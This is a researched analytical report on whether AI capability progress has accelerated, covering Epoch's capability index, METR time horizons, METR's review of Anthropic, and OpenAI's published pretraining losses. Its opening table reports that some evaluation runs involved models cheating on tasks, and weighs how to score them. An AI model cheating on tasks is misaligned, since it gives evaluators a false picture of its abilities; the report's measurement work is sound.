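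| Treatment of the runs with cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 5 hours |
| Discard them | 56% | 7.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60% | 10 hours |

The choice of scoring rule changes the result here by one doubling, or seven months of progress at the pace METR first reported. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as success exaggerates the trend. Counting it as failure can produce a false slowdown, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating.

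### The problem of units

A serious objection to both measures is that whether progress is "linear" or "accelerating" depends partly on the scale, as the imaginary model that gained one logit a year showed. Epoch AI calls the ECI's scale abstract, and three models released a year apart with scores of 130, 140 and 150 would show steady progress on it. On OTIS Mock AIME, they would score roughly 12%, 62% and 95%, which looks like a slowdown, but their odds of solving a problem would be about 0.14, 1.6 and 20, which looks like rapid acceleration. The time horizon has a similar problem because minutes are a real unit of time but not of ability. Going from 1 minute to 2 may not be as large an advance as going from 8 hours to 16.

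A claim that progress has slowed is a comparison with the past, so the measure only has to be consistent over its own range. The ECI's anchor points of 130 and 150 are arbitrary, but choosing different ones would multiply the old and new slopes by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio could still mislead if the scale is compressed at one end.

The ECI and the time horizon are also built very differently, and Epoch AI found that progress on both sped up in 2024, by 90% on the ECI from April and by 40% on the time horizon from October. To produce this by accident, both scales would have to be distorted at about the same place. But both measures depend heavily on coding and largely cover the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

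The best reply is to test how well each curve predicts the scores of later models. If a straight line on some scale predicts them better than the alternatives, it is a useful description of progress, whether or not the scale's units have any deeper meaning. But no reply can establish that a 14-point gain in 2026 is as large an advance as a 14-point gain in 2024. That comparison requires looking at what the models can do.

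### Tests for a change of trend

Epoch AI ran the simplest test on models from December 2021 to December 2025. The analysts kept only the 17 models that had set a new record, then fitted two straight lines meeting at a breakpoint. They tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

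Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch checked whether the improvement justified the extra parameters. The evidence favored two lines by a factor of 13.5 under AIC, a standard criterion, and by a factor of 5.7 under BIC, a stricter one. Epoch also repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and two lines scored better in about 90% of them under AIC and about 80% under BIC.

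| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

This is good but not overwhelming evidence of a speed-up. AIC and BIC treat the breakpoint as an ordinary parameter, but Epoch chose it from thousands of candidates, so both factors probably overstate the evidence. Epoch also notes that it didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve. The test gives much clearer evidence against a slowdown after 2024, because a slowdown would need a speed-up factor below 1, and the interval starts at 1.3.

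Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a break, an exponential and a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the capabilities of models released in the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Extra parameters give no automatic advantage in this test, because a curve that fits the noise will predict badly.

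The analysts did this for four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that they built from several math benchmarks
- an index that they built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

The first three had sped up relative to a single straight line. Two lines described them best overall, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact shape.

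WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. Still, the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and math, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all.

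The faster pace has continued in the latest public figures. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score among reasoning models had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

The slower figure of 6 points a year averages a long pause and a fast recovery. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Over the next year, until GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025, the best score for a model without reasoning rose by 11 points, so progress among these models had sped up too. This may also explain why Epoch's breakpoint falls five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Another possible explanation is that the two lines in that test had to meet, so a sudden jump in September could only appear as a steeper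 climb that began earlier.

### The pace at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks, from August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding, that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is about two years of progress in one, measured against a baseline that already included the first year of reasoning models.

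METR's own judgment is more cautious than that interval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but thinks the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. The index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Another concern is that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which is plausible given how long GPT-4 held the record. METR also thinks the estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress.

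Much of the result depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes these newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change of pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

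Mixing released and unreleased models can make progress look somewhat faster if the analyst dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training. Suppose that the unreleased models at the end of a one-year period are therefore counted two months earlier than they would be by release date. At 14 points a year, this adds about 2.3 points and raises the apparent pace by a sixth, far less than a factor of 1.9.

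Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to interpret much of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

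Epoch AI's data provide a rough public check, although they cover all developers and not just Anthropic. The trend in Epoch's reasoning records was about 13 points a year before October 2025 and about 18 after, roughly 1.4 times as fast. The difference is a little over two standard errors. METR's result also shows a speed-up, but no model in Epoch's data beat the June 2026 record in the following 12 weeks, so these data are only weak evidence of one.

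None of this is evidence about returns to compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and very tentatively attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

### The case for a curve that levels off

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data supports a plateau about as well as it supports exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record models, the newest from November 2025, and its steepest point was on 6 June 2025. If that is right, each later gain should be smaller than the last. Their curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

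That comparison depends on the units. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, in minutes. On that scale the early models barely affect the fit, because GPT-2's horizon was only a few seconds, and a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors isn't fair.

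The close fit is also weak evidence for the curve, which is mostly fitting noise. A mean squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes, but the interval for the newest model in the set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, runs from 75 to 348 minutes.

The curve implies a ceiling near 200 minutes. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its ceiling, and record models released around June 2025, when the curve is steepest, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the curve's dataset and reached 289 minutes. Its uncertainty interval includes 200, so this result alone doesn't refute the curve. But Epoch's tests in April 2026, which used METR's revised task set, also favored acceleration over a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas a plateau would have produced deceleration.

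Ge and colleagues' more interesting proposal is to split ability into two parts that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base part represents pretraining and ordinary post-training, and the reasoning part represents training models to think at length. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. In the group's preferred version, each part follows its own S-curve. The group estimated that the base part grew fastest in November 2024 and that the reasoning part would grow fastest in June 2026. The product can look exponential as long as a new S-curve starts rising steeply before the last one flattens. The group proved this for an idealized series of evenly spaced S-curves, whose product grows exponentially at first, then slows and eventually levels off.

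This is a reasonable account of how technology often develops, and it explains how a steady trend could hide falling returns to any one method. But it can't show that a plateau is near, because a model with two S-curves and no third has to level off, whatever the data. Ge and colleagues say that their forecast assumes no further breakthrough of similar size. It stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, so data from the months after that are the best test of it. METR's assessment of Anthropic covers data up to October 2026 and shows the opposite of a plateau, though on a different scale and at only one company.

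The acceleration may be real but temporary. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer that spends 1% of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, the spending can at most double unless the whole budget grows.

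Epoch's two lines suggest that the extra progress since reasoning models appeared came mostly from a faster climb rather than a one-time jump. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line stood 4.7 points above the other one. By June 2026 it had risen another 24.7 points, while the slower line would have risen only about 11. The steeper slope therefore accounts for nearly 14 points of the extra progress, compared with less than 5 for the jump. The 14-point figure may be too high because the slower line includes GPT-4's long pause, but it would have to be several times too high for the jump to be the main cause.

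So the speed-up was not a single step, but it could still be a phase that lasts two or three years and then ends. A fall in the slope would suggest that the phase is ending, so the next question is how soon anyone would notice the fall.

### How soon would a slowdown show?

Suppose the record has been rising by 15 ECI points a year and the pace suddenly halves to 7.5. New records arrive about every seven weeks, or about four in six months and eight in a year. Each record lands above or below the trend by chance, with an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points. That assumption is slightly cautious, since the 13 records in Epoch's latest data scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points.

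An analyst fits a straight line to the records since the change. The standard error of its slope is

SE = s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the scatter, tᵢ is the date of each record in years and t̄ is the average date. With records spread evenly from the first day of the period to the last:

| Time since the change | Records | SE of the new slope | Size of the 7.5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 4.0 points a year | 1.9 standard errors |
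| 12 months | 8 | 1.6 points a year | 4.6 standard errors |

If the pace of progress halved, the change would be barely visible after six months. Chance alone produces a drop this large about 3% of the time, and more often for someone who checks every month and reports the worst reading. After a year, the evidence would look conclusive. It takes this long because the length of time the records span matters more than how many there are. Doubling the period doubles both.

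The table is too optimistic, mainly because it assumes that each record's error is independent. Successive records depend on many of the same benchmarks, so a flawed test that inflates one model's score probably inflates the next one's too. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 reasoning records, and successive models from one company share methods and often data. These errors come in runs, and a run of scores that are too high followed by a run that are too low looks just like a slowdown. Eight such records contain less information than eight independent ones. If neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the drop after a year stands out by 3.6 standard errors instead of 4.6. The six-month figure hardly changes, because an error that affects all four records equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

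Neighboring errors in Epoch's 13 records are almost uncorrelated, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation. The records also can't reveal an error that grows steadily. If developers tune their models to the index's benchmarks a little more each year, the effect becomes part of the slope, and more data won't average it out.

The old slope is also uncertain. Epoch's interval of 13 to 18 points a year corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5. Accounting for both this error and the correlation reduces the one-year result to 2.9 standard errors. At a slower pace, fewer new models would probably set records, too.

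Epoch AI is more optimistic about detecting an acceleration. In its simulations, a doubling of the pace was reliably detectable within two to three months. But a doubling from 15 to 30 changes the slope by twice as much as a halving from 15 does. The simulations also assumed a single abrupt change, and Epoch acknowledges that real changes may be more gradual.

The records of early 2025 could have caused a false alarm of this kind. OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 on 17 December 2024, and the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 144.6, came 15 weeks later. The rate between the two was about 7 points a year, half the trend. Sixteen days later, o3 raised the record by another 2.4 points, back above the long-run line. Milder slowdowns would take even longer to confirm than a halving. Detecting a fall from 15 points a year to 12 at three standard errors would take about a year and a half of records,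 even if the errors were independent and the old slope were known exactly.

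## What does the training loss itself show?

OpenAI's published loss figures show that its base models barely got better at predicting text between early 2023 and the end of 2025, then improved quickly in 2026. These figures are the best public evidence about the pace of pretraining progress. They can't show whether returns to compute fell, because OpenAI published the losses by date without the amount of compute used to train each model.

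### Why the figures were missing

Pretraining minimizes next-token error, so loss on held-out text is the most direct sign of whether it is working. Loss doesn't depend on an answer key or harness that could be faulty, and because it averages many small predictions, it moves smoothly where a benchmark score may jump. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

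To calculate the loss, an outsider needs the probability that the base model gave to each actual token. Companies sell access to post-trained models, which give different probabilities. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the small AI developer Magic, notes that the base models for Claude, Gemini and GPT aren't openly available. Developers also treated their loss measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. So for two years, people relied on benchmarks, launches and rumor to argue about whether pretraining had stalled.

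On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 in Pachocki's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's internal code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI had already used its code repository this way for GPT-4.5, and had kept it out of the training data to prevent contamination. Because the test text is secret, nobody else can repeat the measurement without OpenAI's permission.

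### A stall and then a steep fall

| Model | Released | Loss of its base model | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| The model that began solving open math problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

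The first two values and the last are Pachocki's. The middle three come from Kaplan's comparison of the two companies, which IT之家 reported in Chinese in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The right-hand column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. The fact that all of these losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.92 doesn't indicate better models, because Chinchilla's loss was measured on different text, and code is unusually predictable.

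The model at 0.76 was probably GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that one of these produced the company's Navier–Stokes result. The chart also includes a newer internal model with an even lower loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out that internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

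The factor of seven depends heavily on the choice of baseline. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by roughly 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already that large. The slow line averages a quick drop and a long stall. The published values allow a rough separation, if the loss at the end of 2025 was about 0.90 and a model had reached 0.76 by November 2026:

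| Period | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (4 to 12 months, depending on the version of GPT-3.5) | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (33 months) | about 0.01 | about 0.004 |
| GPT-5.2 to November 2026 (11 months) | about 0.14 | about 0.15 |

The pace in 2026 is dozens of times faster than during the stall, but it may be no faster than during the step to GPT-4. The figure for that earlier step is rough, because it relies on two rounded losses and on release dates, which can be many months after training ends. Still, it makes the 2026 pace look more like a return to an earlier one than a new one.

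### Weaker returns or little scaling?

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the series confirms what he had been saying for a year, and he is right about 2026. But people who claimed in late 2024 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were also right, at least about the loss of the models it released. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

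The stall is much weaker evidence about why the loss stopped falling. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The losses fit that claim, since GPT-4o and o1 are both at about 0.904 and o3 is at 0.902. If it is correct, several points on the flat stretch come from one pretraining run or light updates to it, so they are no evidence about what a much larger run would have achieved.

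GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower, a fall of 3.7%. By Hoffmann's fit, ten times as much compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by 3.5%. So if GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, its loss fell by about as much as expected. This check is rough because the texts and their lowest achievable losses differ, methods changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. Although GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment, its loss shows no sign that the scaling law stopped holding.

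OpenAI then went back to smaller base models, and according to Mowshowitz it did not match GPT-4.5's loss again until GPT-5.5 in 2026. Most of the steep fall came after that. gw argues that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, using the computing power it had accumulated. As support, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw thinks Cotra and colleagues should have considered this explanation before more exotic ones.

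OpenAI's own account is similar. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* cites a footnote in Pachocki's post that attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The footnote adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Neither account separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods. If compute and the quality of methods both rose sharply in the same year, the loss would fall steeply whether the return on each tenfold increase in compute had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

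"Failed to scale up" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company never managed to keep a huge run stable, which would teach it little about returns, or that it completed the run and shelved the model because the loss was disappointing, which would teach it a great deal. A shelved model might not appear in a series of models the company chose to list. Little scaling seems the more likely explanation for the stall, given the shared base model and GPT-4.5's respectable loss, but evidence of abandoned runs could change that judgment.

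The loss later fell by another 0.14 on the same text, so closeness to the irreducible floor does not explain the earlier stall. Nobody knows where that floor is. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed 35% of the reducible loss if the floor is at 0.50, and 56% if it is at 0.65. Mint reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the metric's weaknesses and expects apparent progress to slow as models approach it, even though smaller drops would then represent larger gains in intelligence. A future flattening of this curve will therefore also be hard to interpret.

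### Could the shape come from the measurement?

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. By itself this is a minor problem, because every model predicts the same text. An unrepresentative sample would shift all the losses in roughly the same way, and it is hard to see how it could keep them level for almost three years and then lower them.

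A more serious possibility is that the training data changed. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, they would predict the company's code better without improving as much at law or history. Raschka lists the amount of code in the mix among the unglamorous decisions that still produce pretraining gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had the same problem when they compared models trained on public text collections from different years. They rejected loss on a fixed dataset as a measure because the training data varied. Instead, they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted the extra noise.

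The mix of training data could also make the stall misleading. A developer that devotes more of its training to images, speech and other languages may improve the model considerably without changing its loss on English-language code. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki concedes that loss on code is a bad guide to the earliest GPT models' overall capability.

The 2026 fall in loss is unlikely to come from code alone, given how much the models also improved at mathematics that year, but the 0.156 a year probably overstates the improvement on everything else. OpenAI could show how much of the fall is general by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text.

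### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A longer token contains more text and is harder to predict, so a model with longer tokens has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing by the amount of text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

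Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the loss into bits. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, which gives 0.325 bits per byte. An equally good model whose tokens average 4.4 bytes would have the same bits per byte but a loss of 0.99 per token. A 10% difference in token length can therefore make two equally good models appear as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

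OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about twice as many distinct tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o would look worse than it was. For example, if o200k's tokens were 3% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.878 in GPT-4's tokens, and part of the stall would disappear.

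The tokenizer can't explain the flat stretch from GPT-4o to o3 if both used o200k. It also isn't a plausible cause of the fall in 2026. To turn 0.90 into 0.76 without any improvement, OpenAI would have had to switch to tokens about 16% shorter, which would make its models slower and more expensive to run.

Microsoft has supplied the first comparable figure from another company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the set with OpenAI's permission and didn't need to convert the figure because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this a special case and said that laboratories might generally need bits per byte and other test sets.

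Even so, 0.819 doesn't prove that Microsoft's base model equals OpenAI's in general, because the two companies may have trained on very different amounts of code. Measuring in bits per byte doesn't correct for that, or for several smaller problems that Magic found when it compared its base models with those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. Models can learn the quirks of the software that extracted their training text from web pages and PDFs, so Magic prepared its tests with different software. It also suspected that one of Nvidia's models had memorized numbers and phrases from medical documents, because the model predicted them surprisingly well even after another AI had reworded the documents.

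### Loss against compute

Raschka would love to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Magic has published such a chart for its own models. The company trained four of them with one recipe, each with roughly ten times as much compute as the last, and measured their loss in bits per byte on text that it had kept out of training:

| Training compute (operations) | Private code | Research papers | Worked math solutions |
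|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^21 | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 1.1 × 10^22 | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

The steps in compute aren't exactly tenfold. Adjusted for that, the loss on private code fell by 0.023, 0.017 and 0.008 per tenfold increase. With the exponent from Hoffmann's original fit, each drop would be about 70% as large as the one before. In Magic's data, the second drop was 76% as large as the first on code, 80% on papers and 94% on math. The third was only 45% to 55% as large as the second.

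So on all three kinds of text, the largest run improved less than expected from the earlier ones. Falling returns would look like this, and OpenAI's series doesn't show the same pattern. But the evidence is weak because it comes from a single run, which Magic measured itself. Magic doesn't give the model's size or the number of training tokens, so we can't rule out that it divided its compute badly, repeated some of its data or used settings that suited smaller models. The run is also not large by frontier standards.

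### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's comparison shows how far ability can move while loss stands still. He set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, whose values differ somewhat from Epoch AI's. IT之家 gives these figures:

| Model | Loss of its base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
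| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Someone who tracked only the loss in those years would have concluded that progress had stalled, when it was rapid.

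This matters for policy because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that depend partly on loss. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable, and that it could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. He also warns that a measure is easier to game once it becomes a target. If a limit on loss took effect, later losses would be weaker evidence about scaling, because developers would have a reason to keep the reported figures high.

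A low loss doesn't guarantee correct answers either, a caution that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity can be the less accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.53. The other is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, so its few mistakes raise its loss to 0.69. Base models trained on enormous amounts of text are seldom this overconfident, so the problem is probably small in OpenAI's series.

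### Do abilities appear at particular losses?

Pachocki links loss to specific abilities as well as to progress in pretraining. He associates fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics with losses below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he writes that groundbreaking results began to arrive when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

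He acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, which makes the list much weaker evidence. Any quantity that fell from one generation of models to the next, including the price per token, could be labeled afterwards with what each generation could do. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematical breakthrough but doubts that it shows causation, since so much else about the models was improving at the same time. The forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 won't settle this either, because OpenAI doesn't know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them, so almost any surprising result could count as a success.

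A fairer test would give the same post-training to base models with different losses. Magic did something close to this when it gave its two largest models a short course of reinforcement learning on math, then tested them on 400 private competition problems. The model with a loss of 0.647 on worked math solutions solved 31%, and the one with a loss of 0.587 solved 72%. A 9% lower loss therefore went with more than twice as many solved problems, which supports Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better base model. But Magic measured the reinforcement learning as a share of each model's own pretraining compute, so the larger model probably received more of it, which may explain some of the gap.

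## How much of the gain comes from more compute, and how much from post-training and better methods?

Ivanov (2026) estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that about half of recent progress in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, came without any improvement in the base model's loss. Larger pretraining runs explain only part of the other half, because better data and training methods also lower the loss. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for closed models.

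Rising record scores therefore don't prove that returns to compute are holding up. *Scaling AI* (2023), from CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, estimated how more compute alone would affect the pass rate of AI-written programs. In its estimate, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. A $1 billion model would reach only about 80%, and a $1 trillion model 90%. But record pass rates had already passed those figures because people had found better ways to use existing models, so a chart of the records would have hidden the steep diminishing returns in the estimate.

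### How the split depends on the pace of better methods

Analysts often combine the two causes into effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor G:

L = E + A·(G·C)^(−a)

G is how many times more compute a reference year's methods would need to reach the same loss as newer methods. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that the largest developers' compute grows fivefold a year and that G grows 2.8-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 14-fold a year. On a log scale, compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 14, or 61%, of that growth.

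The 2.8 figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which is wide enough to greatly change the estimate of how much of the gain comes from better methods.

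The growth of compute is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That means compute grew at most 1.55-fold a year for these models, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs.

| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share if compute grows fivefold a year | Compute's share if it grows 1.55-fold |
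|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 times | 28% | 10% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 54% | 24% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 61% | 30% |
| 22 months | 1.5 times | 81% | 54% |

People can use this table to argue either that progress comes mostly from compute or that it comes mostly from better methods. The estimate by Ho and colleagues also covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

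Better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work, so it is wrong to divide the credit as if the two were independent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users. If compute stopped growing, the efficiency gains would probably slow as well.

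### Ways to separate the causes

Researchers have four main ways to pull compute and methods apart, and each leaves something mixed together.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Models of one family at several sizes | Date and most methods | Text per parameter; how much the small models learned from a larger one's output; quality of post-training at each size |
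| One base model with different post-training | Pretraining | Length of the answers; whether the base model is really the same |
| Regression of capability on date and log compute, or on date and loss | Compute or loss, statistically | Everything else that changes with the date, including inference compute and tuning to tests |
| Equal inference budgets | Tokens or dollars per answer | All differences in training; the choice of budget |

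Meta's Llama 3 models are a good example of the first comparison. Meta released eight text-only versions, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits their benchmark scores against pretraining compute and extends the trend to GPT-4.5, using an estimate that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend, which agrees with the rough check on its loss in the previous section.

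GPT-4.5 was newer than the Llama models, though, and probably had better post-training, which could have raised its score enough to hide a fall in the return to compute. A commenter on the post points this out and says the problem is very hard to resolve without access to the base models. The trend is also weakly supported because it relies on small Llama models, and *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found scaling estimates built from small models unreliable.

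A regression needs data on many models, and it can separate the effect of compute from the effect of time only if compute didn't rise in exact proportion to release date. The useful cases are recent small models and old large ones. The results also depend on the form of the equation. An appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* tests an equation that includes total compute but not how it was split between model size and data. That equation predicted new models far worse than the alternatives did.

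### The best score that a compute budget can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They took about 5,000 open-weight models from public leaderboards and evaluated more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve of score against the logarithm of pretraining compute, placed so that only the top 2% of post-trained models at each level of compute would score higher.

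They then fitted the curve to one period, aiming for 98% of models to fall below it, and tested it on the next. If better methods had raised the attainable score at a fixed budget, too many of the newer models would have landed above the old curve. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the share below the curve stayed within 2 points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems, the attainable score kept rising.

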